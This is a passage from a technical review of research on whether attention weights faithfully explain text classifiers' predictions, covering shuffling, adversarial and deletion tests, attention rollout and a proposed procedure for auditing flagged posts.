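The same formula explains the diabetes exception. Suppose a discharge summary has one decisive word whose state has a value of 4, and every other state has a value of −2. If the decisive word has weight $\alpha_1$, the average is $6\alpha_1-2$. A weight of 0.9 gives an average of 3.4, and no other weight on that word gives the same prediction. If the summary has no such word, the average is −2 whatever the weights. Jain and Wallace likewise suggest that a few highly reliable words identify the diabetic patients.

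In a task like this, attention is more informative about flagged cases than about unflagged ones. The flagged cases would include false positives caused by a single misleading word, although the evidence in that word's hidden state may come from neighbouring words.

Shuffling also has little effect when the hidden states are alike. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how alike they are with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text. A value of 1 means the states all point the same way. In ordinary LSTMs, average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets.

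They then added a penalty for high conicity to the training loss, which reduced conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the outputs much more. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the ordinary LSTM on all eight text-classification datasets, though it fell by five points on CNN questions. The insensitivity that Jain and Wallace found therefore comes partly from the LSTM encoder, not from attention.

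### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation among several, so an alternative doesn't prove the original wrong.

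Changing the attention weights while holding the hidden states fixed is a fair test of whether the final layer needed those particular weights, but it can't show that another model of the same design would have produced different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that take the rest of the model into account.

"Attention is not not Explanation" retrained the LSTM with equal attention on every word. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of news articles, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. The paper dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". F1 fell more on the diabetes dataset, from 0.775 to 0.706.

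**Variation across seeds.** They trained eight models that differed only in random seed and compared the attention weights. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot with the seed alone, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less striking.

**Weights transferred to a simpler model.** They trained a network that processes each word separately and forced it to use attention weights from other sources. If the LSTM's weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 for the positive class.

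| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned for itself, so they were not arbitrary.

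**A whole model trained to attend differently.** The weights in the last row came from a new LSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the ordinary model's predictions while moving its attention away. For each text, its loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ is the ordinary one. This resembles attention supervision with the sign reversed, since it rewards distance from a target. The table shows the results with λ at 0.001, the setting that produced the transferred weights.

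| Dataset | F1: ordinary LSTM | F1: trained to attend differently | Average change in output | Distance between attention weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easily attention can change. For the same change in output, Jain and Wallace's search produced a greater distance between the attention weights than training a complete model did. But the table also supports Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, a complete trained model had attention weights almost as different as possible from the original's, and its F1 was no lower. F1 fell substantially only on the diabetes dataset.

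Models trained only to copy the original model's predictions, with λ set to zero, learned attention close to the original's, at distances of 0.04 to 0.10. An LSTM can learn very different attention on these tasks, but it tends not to unless training rewards the difference.

The transfer test is harder to interpret than Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest. The LSTM trained to attend differently may put its weight on "was" because the hidden state there contains information about "waste". That weight would not help a network that sees only the word "was", even if it correctly showed which state the LSTM used. The test therefore measures whether the highlighted words are informative by themselves. This is closer to what a reader wants from a heat map than to faithfulness.

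### Which conclusions survive

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that very different attention weights can give nearly the same predictions on some classification tasks. They wrote that this should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one true account of a model's decision. So Jain and Wallace's warning against reading a heat map as the only reason for a prediction still holds, at least for LSTM classifiers.

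Jain and Wallace's broader conclusion, that standard attention modules provide no meaningful explanation, doesn't follow. The ordinary weights contained useful information about which words mattered for the task. The experiments also included datasets on which the model barely needed attention. Their diabetes result shows that the weights sometimes constrain the prediction.

### Tasks that depend on attention

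In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argued that the dispute had focused on the wrong tasks. In recurrent models that classify a single text, shuffling the attention weights lowered accuracy by about four percentage points on average. For tasks with pairs of texts, such as inference and question answering, it lowered accuracy by 28 to 69 points.

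The design of the two-text models explains much of this difference. In the standard version, the classifier receives only a weighted sum over one text, and the other text influences the result only through the attention weights. Giving all words equal weight therefore kept the hypothesis from reaching the SNLI classifier, and its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels. The weights matter in such a model, but hate-speech and sentiment classifiers usually process one text at a time.

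Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, tested single texts for which attention did seem to be needed, using records from intensive care and from patients who had hip or knee surgery. Correlations between attention and gradients were again modest for the LSTM (average τ of 0.24 to 0.49), and in most cases altering the weights did not change the predictions.

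In a new test, they replaced the attention weights of a trained LSTM with weights from a logistic regression, a linear model that gives each word a fixed score. They computed the new weights by applying a softmax to the sizes of these scores. The table compares the results.

| Prediction | ROC AUC: no attention | ROC AUC: learned attention | ROC AUC: replaced weights | PR AUC: learned attention | PR AUC: replaced weights |
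|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Attention raised ROC AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's reason for dropping the news datasets doesn't seem to apply here. But the study didn't test a version with equal attention weights. An LSTM without attention usually classifies from its final state, so averaging the states of a long record might have produced much of the gain.

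Jain and colleagues conclude that replacing the weights didn't significantly harm performance on most datasets. That holds for the two surgery tasks, but PR AUC fell from 0.47 to 0.41 for death within a year and from 0.58 to 0.48 for the 25 conditions, so ROC AUC alone understates the loss of precision. The replacement weights were also far from arbitrary, because the logistic regression had learned which words predict the outcome. The LSTM apparently needed attention on informative words, but often not in the exact proportions it had learned.

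### Long texts in transformers

These recurrent models are now old, and neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter tested a transformer. Vashishth and colleagues did test BERT and found that shuffling its self-attention weights substantially lowered accuracy, even on single texts. But shuffling in several layers disrupts every token's vector, so this result doesn't show that the [CLS] row explains the label.

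Transformers have their own version of the problem. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that different attention weights can give exactly the same output when a text is long enough. For one head, write the output as $AT$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and each row of $T$ is the vector that one token contributes. One can add a change $\tilde A$ to the weights without affecting the output if

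$$\tilde A\,T = 0,\qquad \tilde A\,\mathbf{1}=0,\qquad A+\tilde A\ge 0 .$$

The first condition keeps the output the same, the second keeps each row of weights summing to one, and the third keeps the weights non-negative. Because a BERT head produces vectors with only 64 independent dimensions, the first two conditions have non-zero solutions whenever a text has more than 65 tokens. All softmax weights are above zero, so a small enough change also meets the third condition.

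HateXplain posts average 27 tokens, so normally only one set of weights can produce a given head output. For a 489-token film review, the weights can change in at least 424 independent directions without changing the head's output. But the proof concerns a head's entire output. Even for a short post, different weights could produce different head outputs that still lead to the same label.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) responds to this proof with an objection similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's. It argues that Brunner and colleagues ignored how the model generates its weights from queries and keys. The model may be unable to compute some of the weights that would give the same output for a given text.

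Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and interpreting only the rest. Naim and Asher (2024) take a similar approach in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* and argue that the remaining part can play a causal role in explaining predictions. Whether attention explains predictions is still an open question. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey since updated with papers up to 2025, describes it as a debate. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of language models, treats attention as a routing signal rather than direct evidence of what information a model uses.

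### What counts as an explanation

The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation must do. If it must identify the unique cause of a prediction, then getting the same prediction from very different weights is a serious objection to treating attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace's argument about "waste" and "was" relies on this standard.

That standard can be too strict for text classification. Naim and Asher describe a favourable film review in which any one of several passages would be enough for a positive label. Removing one passage doesn't change the label, so no single passage is necessary, yet a reader would reasonably accept any of them as a reason. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that several explanations may be plausible, but would want the model to highlight them all.

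If an explanation only needs to be one adequate account of a prediction, finding other weights that give the same prediction doesn't disprove it, as Wiegreffe and Pinter hold. But the account must still be true of the model. Attention on one favourable passage is an adequate explanation only if the model used that passage, and the weights alone don't establish this.

An explanation may also only need to convince people. Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. For IMDb reviews with the original attention, they said yes in 84% of cases. Shuffling the attention weights reduced this to 12%, but accuracy fell only from 91% to 84%. The original attention made sense to people, even though the model could predict almost as well without it.

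*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people don't know how the model reached its prediction. Its example is a hypothetical heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would catch more of the model's errors, including false positives, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

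The paper also points out that Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth test assumes two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. If they did, a difference in their attention would show that attention is unfaithful. But one hate-speech classifier could rely on insults and another on group names, and the two would agree on every post that contains both, even though their attention should differ. The LSTM trained to attend differently may likewise have learned to use different evidence, so it doesn't prove that either model's attention is unfaithful.

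Because counterexamples are so easy to find, the paper recommends judging how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs, instead of calling it faithful or unfaithful in general. The diabetes results fit this approach, because the weights constrained the positive predictions much more than the negative ones.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why a developer who wants to know which words mattered would use attention at all. Attribution methods address that question directly. One of them multiplies the gradient of the output by the word's input vector:

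$$\text{score}_i=\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\cdot x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for word $i$ and $f_c$ is the output for class $c$. This takes in the whole computation from the input to the output, whereas an attention weight describes a single step. It costs only one extra backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could simply use the gradients.

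Their argument is strong for a developer looking for the cause of false positives, but attribution methods have problems too. As Bastings and Filippova acknowledge, some give unreliable results, and a separate score for each word can't show how words work together. In "not bad", for example, neither word's score explains the meaning of the phrase. Methods that delete words can also mislead, because the output may change just because the shortened text is unlike the training data.

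## Testing attention weights by deletion and intervention

The shuffling and adversarial tests change a model's attention weights but not the text. Deletion tests instead remove the words that an attention map highlights and run the model again, so anyone can apply them to their own classifier. If the model relied on the highlighted words, its confidence in its label should fall when they are removed and stay about the same when they are the only input.

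### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into scores. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r),$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words.

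Suppose a classifier flags a post with a probability of 0.90. Without the words that received the most attention, the probability is 0.55, and with only those words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful attention map should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If comprehensiveness is negative, the model became more confident after those words were removed.

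A map can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a post contains two insults and either is enough for the label, a map that highlights only one will have a sufficiency near 0, which is good, and a comprehensiveness near 0, which is bad, because it leaves out the other insult.

A drop of 0.35 is also hard to interpret without knowing the drop from deleting the same number of random words. If random deletion lowers the probability to 0.60, the map's drop is only 0.05 larger. DeYoung and colleagues therefore scored random rankings too. They averaged each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words to avoid depending on one cut-off.

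The table shows comprehensiveness for models that run an LSTM with attention on top of BERT. LIME is an attribution method that alters a text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. CoS-E is a set of commonsense questions.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
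| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention was clearly better than random words on film reviews but barely better on FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E. On e-SNLI, the model lost more confidence when it saw only the top attention words (sufficiency 0.583) than when it saw only random words (0.487).

DeYoung and colleagues concluded that attention agrees with people better than gradients do, but is less faithful. The evidence for the first claim is thin. Attention matched human marks better than gradients on four of these five datasets, but the area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.003 to 0.032 higher. Its much larger lead on two sets of very long documents, 0.506 against 0.016 on one of them, is probably an artefact. A map that gives every word the same weight has a precision–recall curve with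 only two points, and joining them with a straight line gives an area of about 0.507 when 1.4% of the words are marked.

Studies of false positives need separate comprehensiveness averages for flagged and unflagged posts. Deleting words from a harmless post usually leaves another harmless post, so comprehensiveness will be near zero for any map of a "normal" prediction.

### Inputs unlike the training data

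The main objection to these scores is that a fragment such as "those are and" is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence might fall because the text is strange rather than because evidence is missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought the objection needed a different argument. They noted that for one trained model, the replaced words clearly caused the drop in confidence, because the tester changed nothing else. But the result may not reflect anything the model learned. Their example is a BERT model that learns sentiment from a list of single words. If a tester replaces the word with a mask symbol, the input is always that symbol alone. The training data never contained this input, so the output depends largely on the random starting values and other training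 settings. An explanation based on that output would not show what the model learned from data, which is what people expect an explanation to show.

Their remedy was to include incomplete texts in training. For every text in a batch, they added a copy that kept the original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Test accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words.

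This fixes the test only for the retrained model, so a developer would also have to deploy that model. Retraining could also increase false positives. A fragment of a hateful post may contain little besides a group's name, and training on it with the label "hateful" could strengthen the model's reliance on that name, which the developer wants to weaken.

Other replies don't change how the model is trained. One is to replace the words with something less unusual than a gap. Another is to compare the effect of deleting the highlighted words with that of deleting the same number of random words, since both deletions produce odd texts. This comparison doesn't fully correct for the oddness, because removing a sentence's content words damages it differently from removing a random mix of words.

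### How many words must go before the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) avoided creating strange texts by deleting attention weights inside the model instead of words from the input. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and left the hidden states unchanged. This tests only whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly, which is less than a reader of a heat map wants to know. They tested classifiers with five or ten classes on three sets of reviews and on questions from Yahoo Answers.

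They first removed only the item with the highest weight. In models that attend to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, this rarely changed the decision. On every dataset, at least 84% of texts kept their label whether the highest-weighted sentence or a random one was removed. Several sentences in a text can each be enough to determine the label, so this result alone does not discredit the weights.

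Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of the ranking downwards until the label changed. In models that attend to words, they often had to remove a large share of the text. An attention map explains little if it takes hundreds of words to account for a decision, even if it ranks them perfectly. The published figures understate this share because they leave out texts whose label never changed.

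Comparing attention with other rankings gives stronger evidence against it as an explanation. Deleting weights from highest to lowest usually changed the decision after fewer deletions than a random order did, but ranking them by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight often took far fewer still. In every model with an encoder that mixes words, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. So there was often a smaller set of weights whose deletion would change the decision than the set found by ranking on attention.

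For example, suppose three hidden states provide evidence of −1, 1 and 4 for the positive class, with attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.6, so the prediction is positive. Removing the most heavily weighted state raises the average to 2.2 and makes the model more certain. Removing the least weighted state lowers the average to −0.25 and flips the label. The gradient picks out that state because, unlike the attention weight, it depends on the evidence.

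This also gave the gradient ranking an advantage, since it estimates the effect of changing a weight and the test changes weights. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted words instead. Averaged over five datasets and five encoders, including BERT, deleting the word with the highest attention changed 5.4% or 8.4% of decisions, depending on the type of attention. Ranking words by attention multiplied by its gradient raised these figures to 8.2% and 11.7%, respectively. The methods came out in the same order as in the test on weights, but the gap was modest.

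### Whether a highlighted word supports the decision

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a word supports the label or counts against it. In the three-state example, the highest weight falls on evidence for the opposite class, and someone reading the heat map would mistake that evidence for the reason for the label.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They removed the input with the largest explanation score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction implied by the score's sign. Attention scores are all positive, so confidence should fall. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, masking it and setting its attention to zero. The table gives the percentage of failures on restaurant reviews, news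 articles and questions about pictures.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention with the sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of its gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The method in the second row selects the same input as the first and only adds a sign, yet it removes between a third and half of the failures. The method in the third row has no signs but often selects a different input, one more likely to support the label. Both changes together remove most of the failures.

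The test counts any rise in confidence as a failure, however small. No single word matters much in a long review, so some failures may be changes of a fraction of a percentage point. The test also covers only one input per text. Still, failure rates near 30% are a good reason not to assume that the most highlighted word in a flagged post caused the flag. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the problem, as Liu and colleagues found almost the same scores for texts that failed their test and texts that passed. Those measures remove many words at once, which hides any rise in confidence from removing the top-ranked word alone.

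### Why the weights can mislead

Part of the difficulty in interpreting attention weights arises before the attention layer. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) put all of an LSTM classifier's attention on one word's hidden state at a time and recorded what the model predicted. The average state gave a probability of 0.89 on AG News and 0.71 on SST, because even neutral words' states had absorbed the sentiment or topic of their neighbours. If only a few words had carried the evidence, most states would have given a probability near 0.5. When almost any state leads to the same label, the weights on those states are weak evidence of which words mattered.

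Tutek and Šnajder then penalised the squared distance between each hidden state and the vector of its own word. The averages fell to 0.62 and 0.59, and the model became more dependent on its attention weights. Shuffling them on IMDb now lowered F1 by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 before, while F1 with the original weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. This dependence doesn't guarantee that the weights are highest on the right words, and Tutek and Šnajder don't claim that their remedy is enough.

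Chrysostomou and Aletras tried to reduce the mixing by multiplying each state's contribution by a learned score for its word. A word's score is the same in every context. With these scores, deleting the word ranked highest by attention times gradient changed up to 14.0% of decisions. But the ranking by attention alone did not improve. For one type of attention, deleting the word with the highest attention weight changed 5.4% of decisions without the scores and 4.3% to 4.8% with them.

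Transformers add a second problem, because what a word contributes to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its weight. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 3 adds a vector of length 0.3, five times as long. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector accounts for this difference, but Liu and colleagues found that the resulting scores failed their test about as often as raw attention. Neither weights nor lengths are ever negative, so the scores also can't show whether a vector pushes towards the label or away from it.

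The third problem is depth, since every layer mixes information from different words again. In preliminary runs by Tutek and Šnajder, shuffling the attention weights on IMDb lowered F1 by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a partial remedy for depth. For each layer $l$ it averages the heads into one matrix $A^{(l)}$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

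$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)} .$$

The new map is the [CLS] row of $R$. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that computing this row is the same as multiplying the weights along each path from a word to [CLS] and adding the products.

Take two layers and the tokens [CLS], "film" and "awful". In the last layer, [CLS] places weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on them, so the raw map points at "film". But suppose that in the first layer "film" placed 0.8 of its attention on "awful" and 0.1 on each of the others, "awful" placed 0.8 on itself and 0.1 on each of the others, and [CLS] spread its attention as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After adding the residual connections, the last [CLS] row is 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The three paths to "awful" then add up to

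$$0.55\times0.15 + 0.40\times0.40 + 0.05\times0.90 = 0.29 .$$

The same calculation gives "film" 0.31. In the raw attention map, "film" had eight times the weight of "awful", but rollout shows that much of the information [CLS] received from "film" had come from "awful".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" symbol, ranked the words by how much the output changed, and compared that ranking with the [CLS] attention. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so on this task it would have done almost as well as rollout.

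The gain was tiny on a more typical classifier. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film-review sentences, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. It also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and it has no negative scores. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses the lack of negative scores by combining the attention graph with gradients and relevance scores, which produces a separate map for each class. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that, without a correction, rollout is biased towards the start of the text in models whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models.

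### Comparing highlighted words with random ones

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, applied the random-word comparison to seven language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They averaged the attention over all layers and heads, kept the top 20% of tokens and removed the rest. They then measured how much of the original prediction survived:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})} ,$$

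where $s$ is the prediction score. Repeating this with 50 random sets of the same size gives a win rate, the percentage of random sets that the highlighted words beat. A map with no information should score about 50%.

They removed the other words either by deleting them or by replacing them with words from other texts, excluding replacements that obviously indicate a label. In one of their examples, a film is described as gorgeous, witty and seductive, with attention on "gorgeous" and "seductive". The score was 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. Deletion gave a score of 0.72, a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Replacement gave a score of 0.61, a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

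The table gives the average win rates for attention, with deletion first and replacement second.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
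| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Win rates ranged from 44.0% to 94.9% under deletion and from 38.3% to 96.3% under replacement. On the same IMDb reviews, attention was an excellent guide to Qwen's decisions but worse than chance for GPT-2. The choice between deletion and replacement usually made little difference, but for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI it changed the win rate by 44 percentage points, from very good to worse than random.

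GPT-2's attention win rate under deletion on SST-2 also depended on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 43.4% to 72.7% across five versions. A faithfulness score therefore applies only to the model, task, prompt and word-removal method used to measure it.

Gradients did better than attention in the older LSTM classifiers, but these results show that this may not hold for current language models. In the deletion tests, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method scored below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. The gradient maps often put the most weight on a word such as "a" at the start of the sentence.

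Basu and Chakraborty then asked whether maps that agree with people are more faithful. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI, they correlated each text's win rate with the overlap between its highlighted words and the human marks. Every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value, though each test used only 351 to 493 texts, too few to rule out a weak correlation of up to about 0.14. GPT-2 classified only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI pairs correctly in the prompt tests, about the rate expected from guessing, so there is little reason to expect the words behind its answers to match human reasons. The results for the other two models are more interesting, but they come from only one dataset, whose annotators followed unusual marking rules.

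### Running the test on a classifier

When the goal is to reduce false positives, the most useful texts to test are the harmless posts that the model flags. A workable test for a BERT-type classifier has five steps.

1. Choose the layer, head or average that readers will see, and don't change it after looking at the results.
2. Collect about 200 wrongly flagged posts and 200 correctly flagged ones. Select the top 20% of words in each, treating the pieces of a split word as one word.
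3. Calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency for those words and for 100 random sets of the same size.
4. Repeat step 3 with replacement instead of deletion. Treat the map as unproven if the two methods disagree.
5. Delete only the top word and record how often the model becomes more confident. If the post names a group, delete the name alone and see whether that lowers the score more.

Steps 3 and 4 take 404 model runs per post, or about 160,000 in total. For short posts, this is a small job on one graphics card.

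Average win rates are more informative here than counts of "significant" posts. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value for one text is 1/101. Basu and Chakraborty used 100 sets for BERT and found that attention was significantly better than random for 33.2% of IMDb reviews and for none of 500 SST-2 excerpts. After their correction for 500 tests, no excerpt could count as significant unless about 50 reached that smallest p-value, so dozens of excerpts could have had good attention maps without any counting as significant.

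### Shifting attention inside language models

Deleting words changes the text, which makes the effects of attention hard to separate from the effects of the missing words. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, instead changed the attention in small language models that predict the next word, and left the text unchanged. They reasoned that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help to carry context forward, so more attention to these tokens might help a model use what came earlier.

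They added a constant to the score of every such token before the softmax, in all layers and heads. With a constant of 2, average attention to these tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, so the intervention shifted a much smaller share of the model's total attention.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances between words but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3B got worse, though it was tested with only two random seeds. Inserting a new comma at a clause boundary, by contrast, damaged predictions less than inserting a random word. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, and that the attention they receive mostly reflects processing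 that happens elsewhere.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern much longer distances. They do not explain in their account of the method how they measured the effects, and their formula for "degradation" uses attention weights, so the percentage points may not measure prediction alone. Applying the same push in every head could also help some heads and disrupt others.

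They also compare how often two models recalled a name from 80 tokens back. OPT-1.3B did so in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. OPT's attention also faded less with distance, so this result is what one would expect if attention helped, although they present it as evidence against a role for attention. The better evidence is that both models recalled more at longer distances, where attention was weaker. Even that is uncertain, because the spacing between the competing names also changed.

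### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness in a way that covers both kinds of test. The first condition is agreement: the explanation's scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. The second is validity: the intervention must be of a kind that the model met in training. If $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change in the output and $\Delta$ the observed one, agreement requires

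$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi .$$

If a map predicts that deleting a word will lower the output by 1.5 and the output falls by 1.9, the map passes only if the tolerance $\xi$ is at least 0.4.

Attention weights don't meet the first condition as they stand, because a weight of 0.4 doesn't imply any particular change in the output. A developer could estimate a conversion factor from validation texts, but a positive factor would still predict that deleting any word lowers the model's confidence, even when deleting it raises that confidence. Most deletion tests on ordinary classifiers fail the second condition, which Hase and colleagues designed their training method to meet.

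Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, wrote the definition for their own language model. The model sees masked words throughout its training, so it meets the validity condition for masking by design. Basu and Chakraborty, by contrast, argue against retraining because an audit should examine the model that people actually use. They use random words and a second removal method to show when unusual inputs are distorting the result.

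## Does supervision make attention a better explanation?

Supervising attention could make the highlighted words more convincing or useful to people, and it could separately make the model depend more on those words. Readers can judge how convincing the words are, but testing whether the model depends on them requires deleting them or using an attribution method that the training did not target.

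### What people make of the maps

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) had crowd workers compare two film-review classifiers. Both used a convolutional network to turn each sentence into a vector, then took a weighted sum of the vectors. One learned its weights from the labels alone, as ordinary attention does. The other also learned from the passages that Zaidan's group had marked, so each of its weights estimated the probability that a person would mark that sentence.

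Workers saw two copies of a review and its label. Each copy highlighted the three sentences to which one of the models had given the most weight. The workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or called the two equal. Strout and colleagues threw out answers from anyone who failed a control question, and required at least two of the remaining workers to agree.

The comparison covered the 166 test reviews that both models had classified correctly. Workers preferred the supervised highlights for 43% of the reviews and the ordinary ones for 20%, and rated the two equal for 36%. They also preferred the ordinary highlights to three random sentences, by 57% to 16%. In the published examples, ordinary attention often picked sentences about the plot, while the supervised model picked sentences giving the reviewer's opinions.

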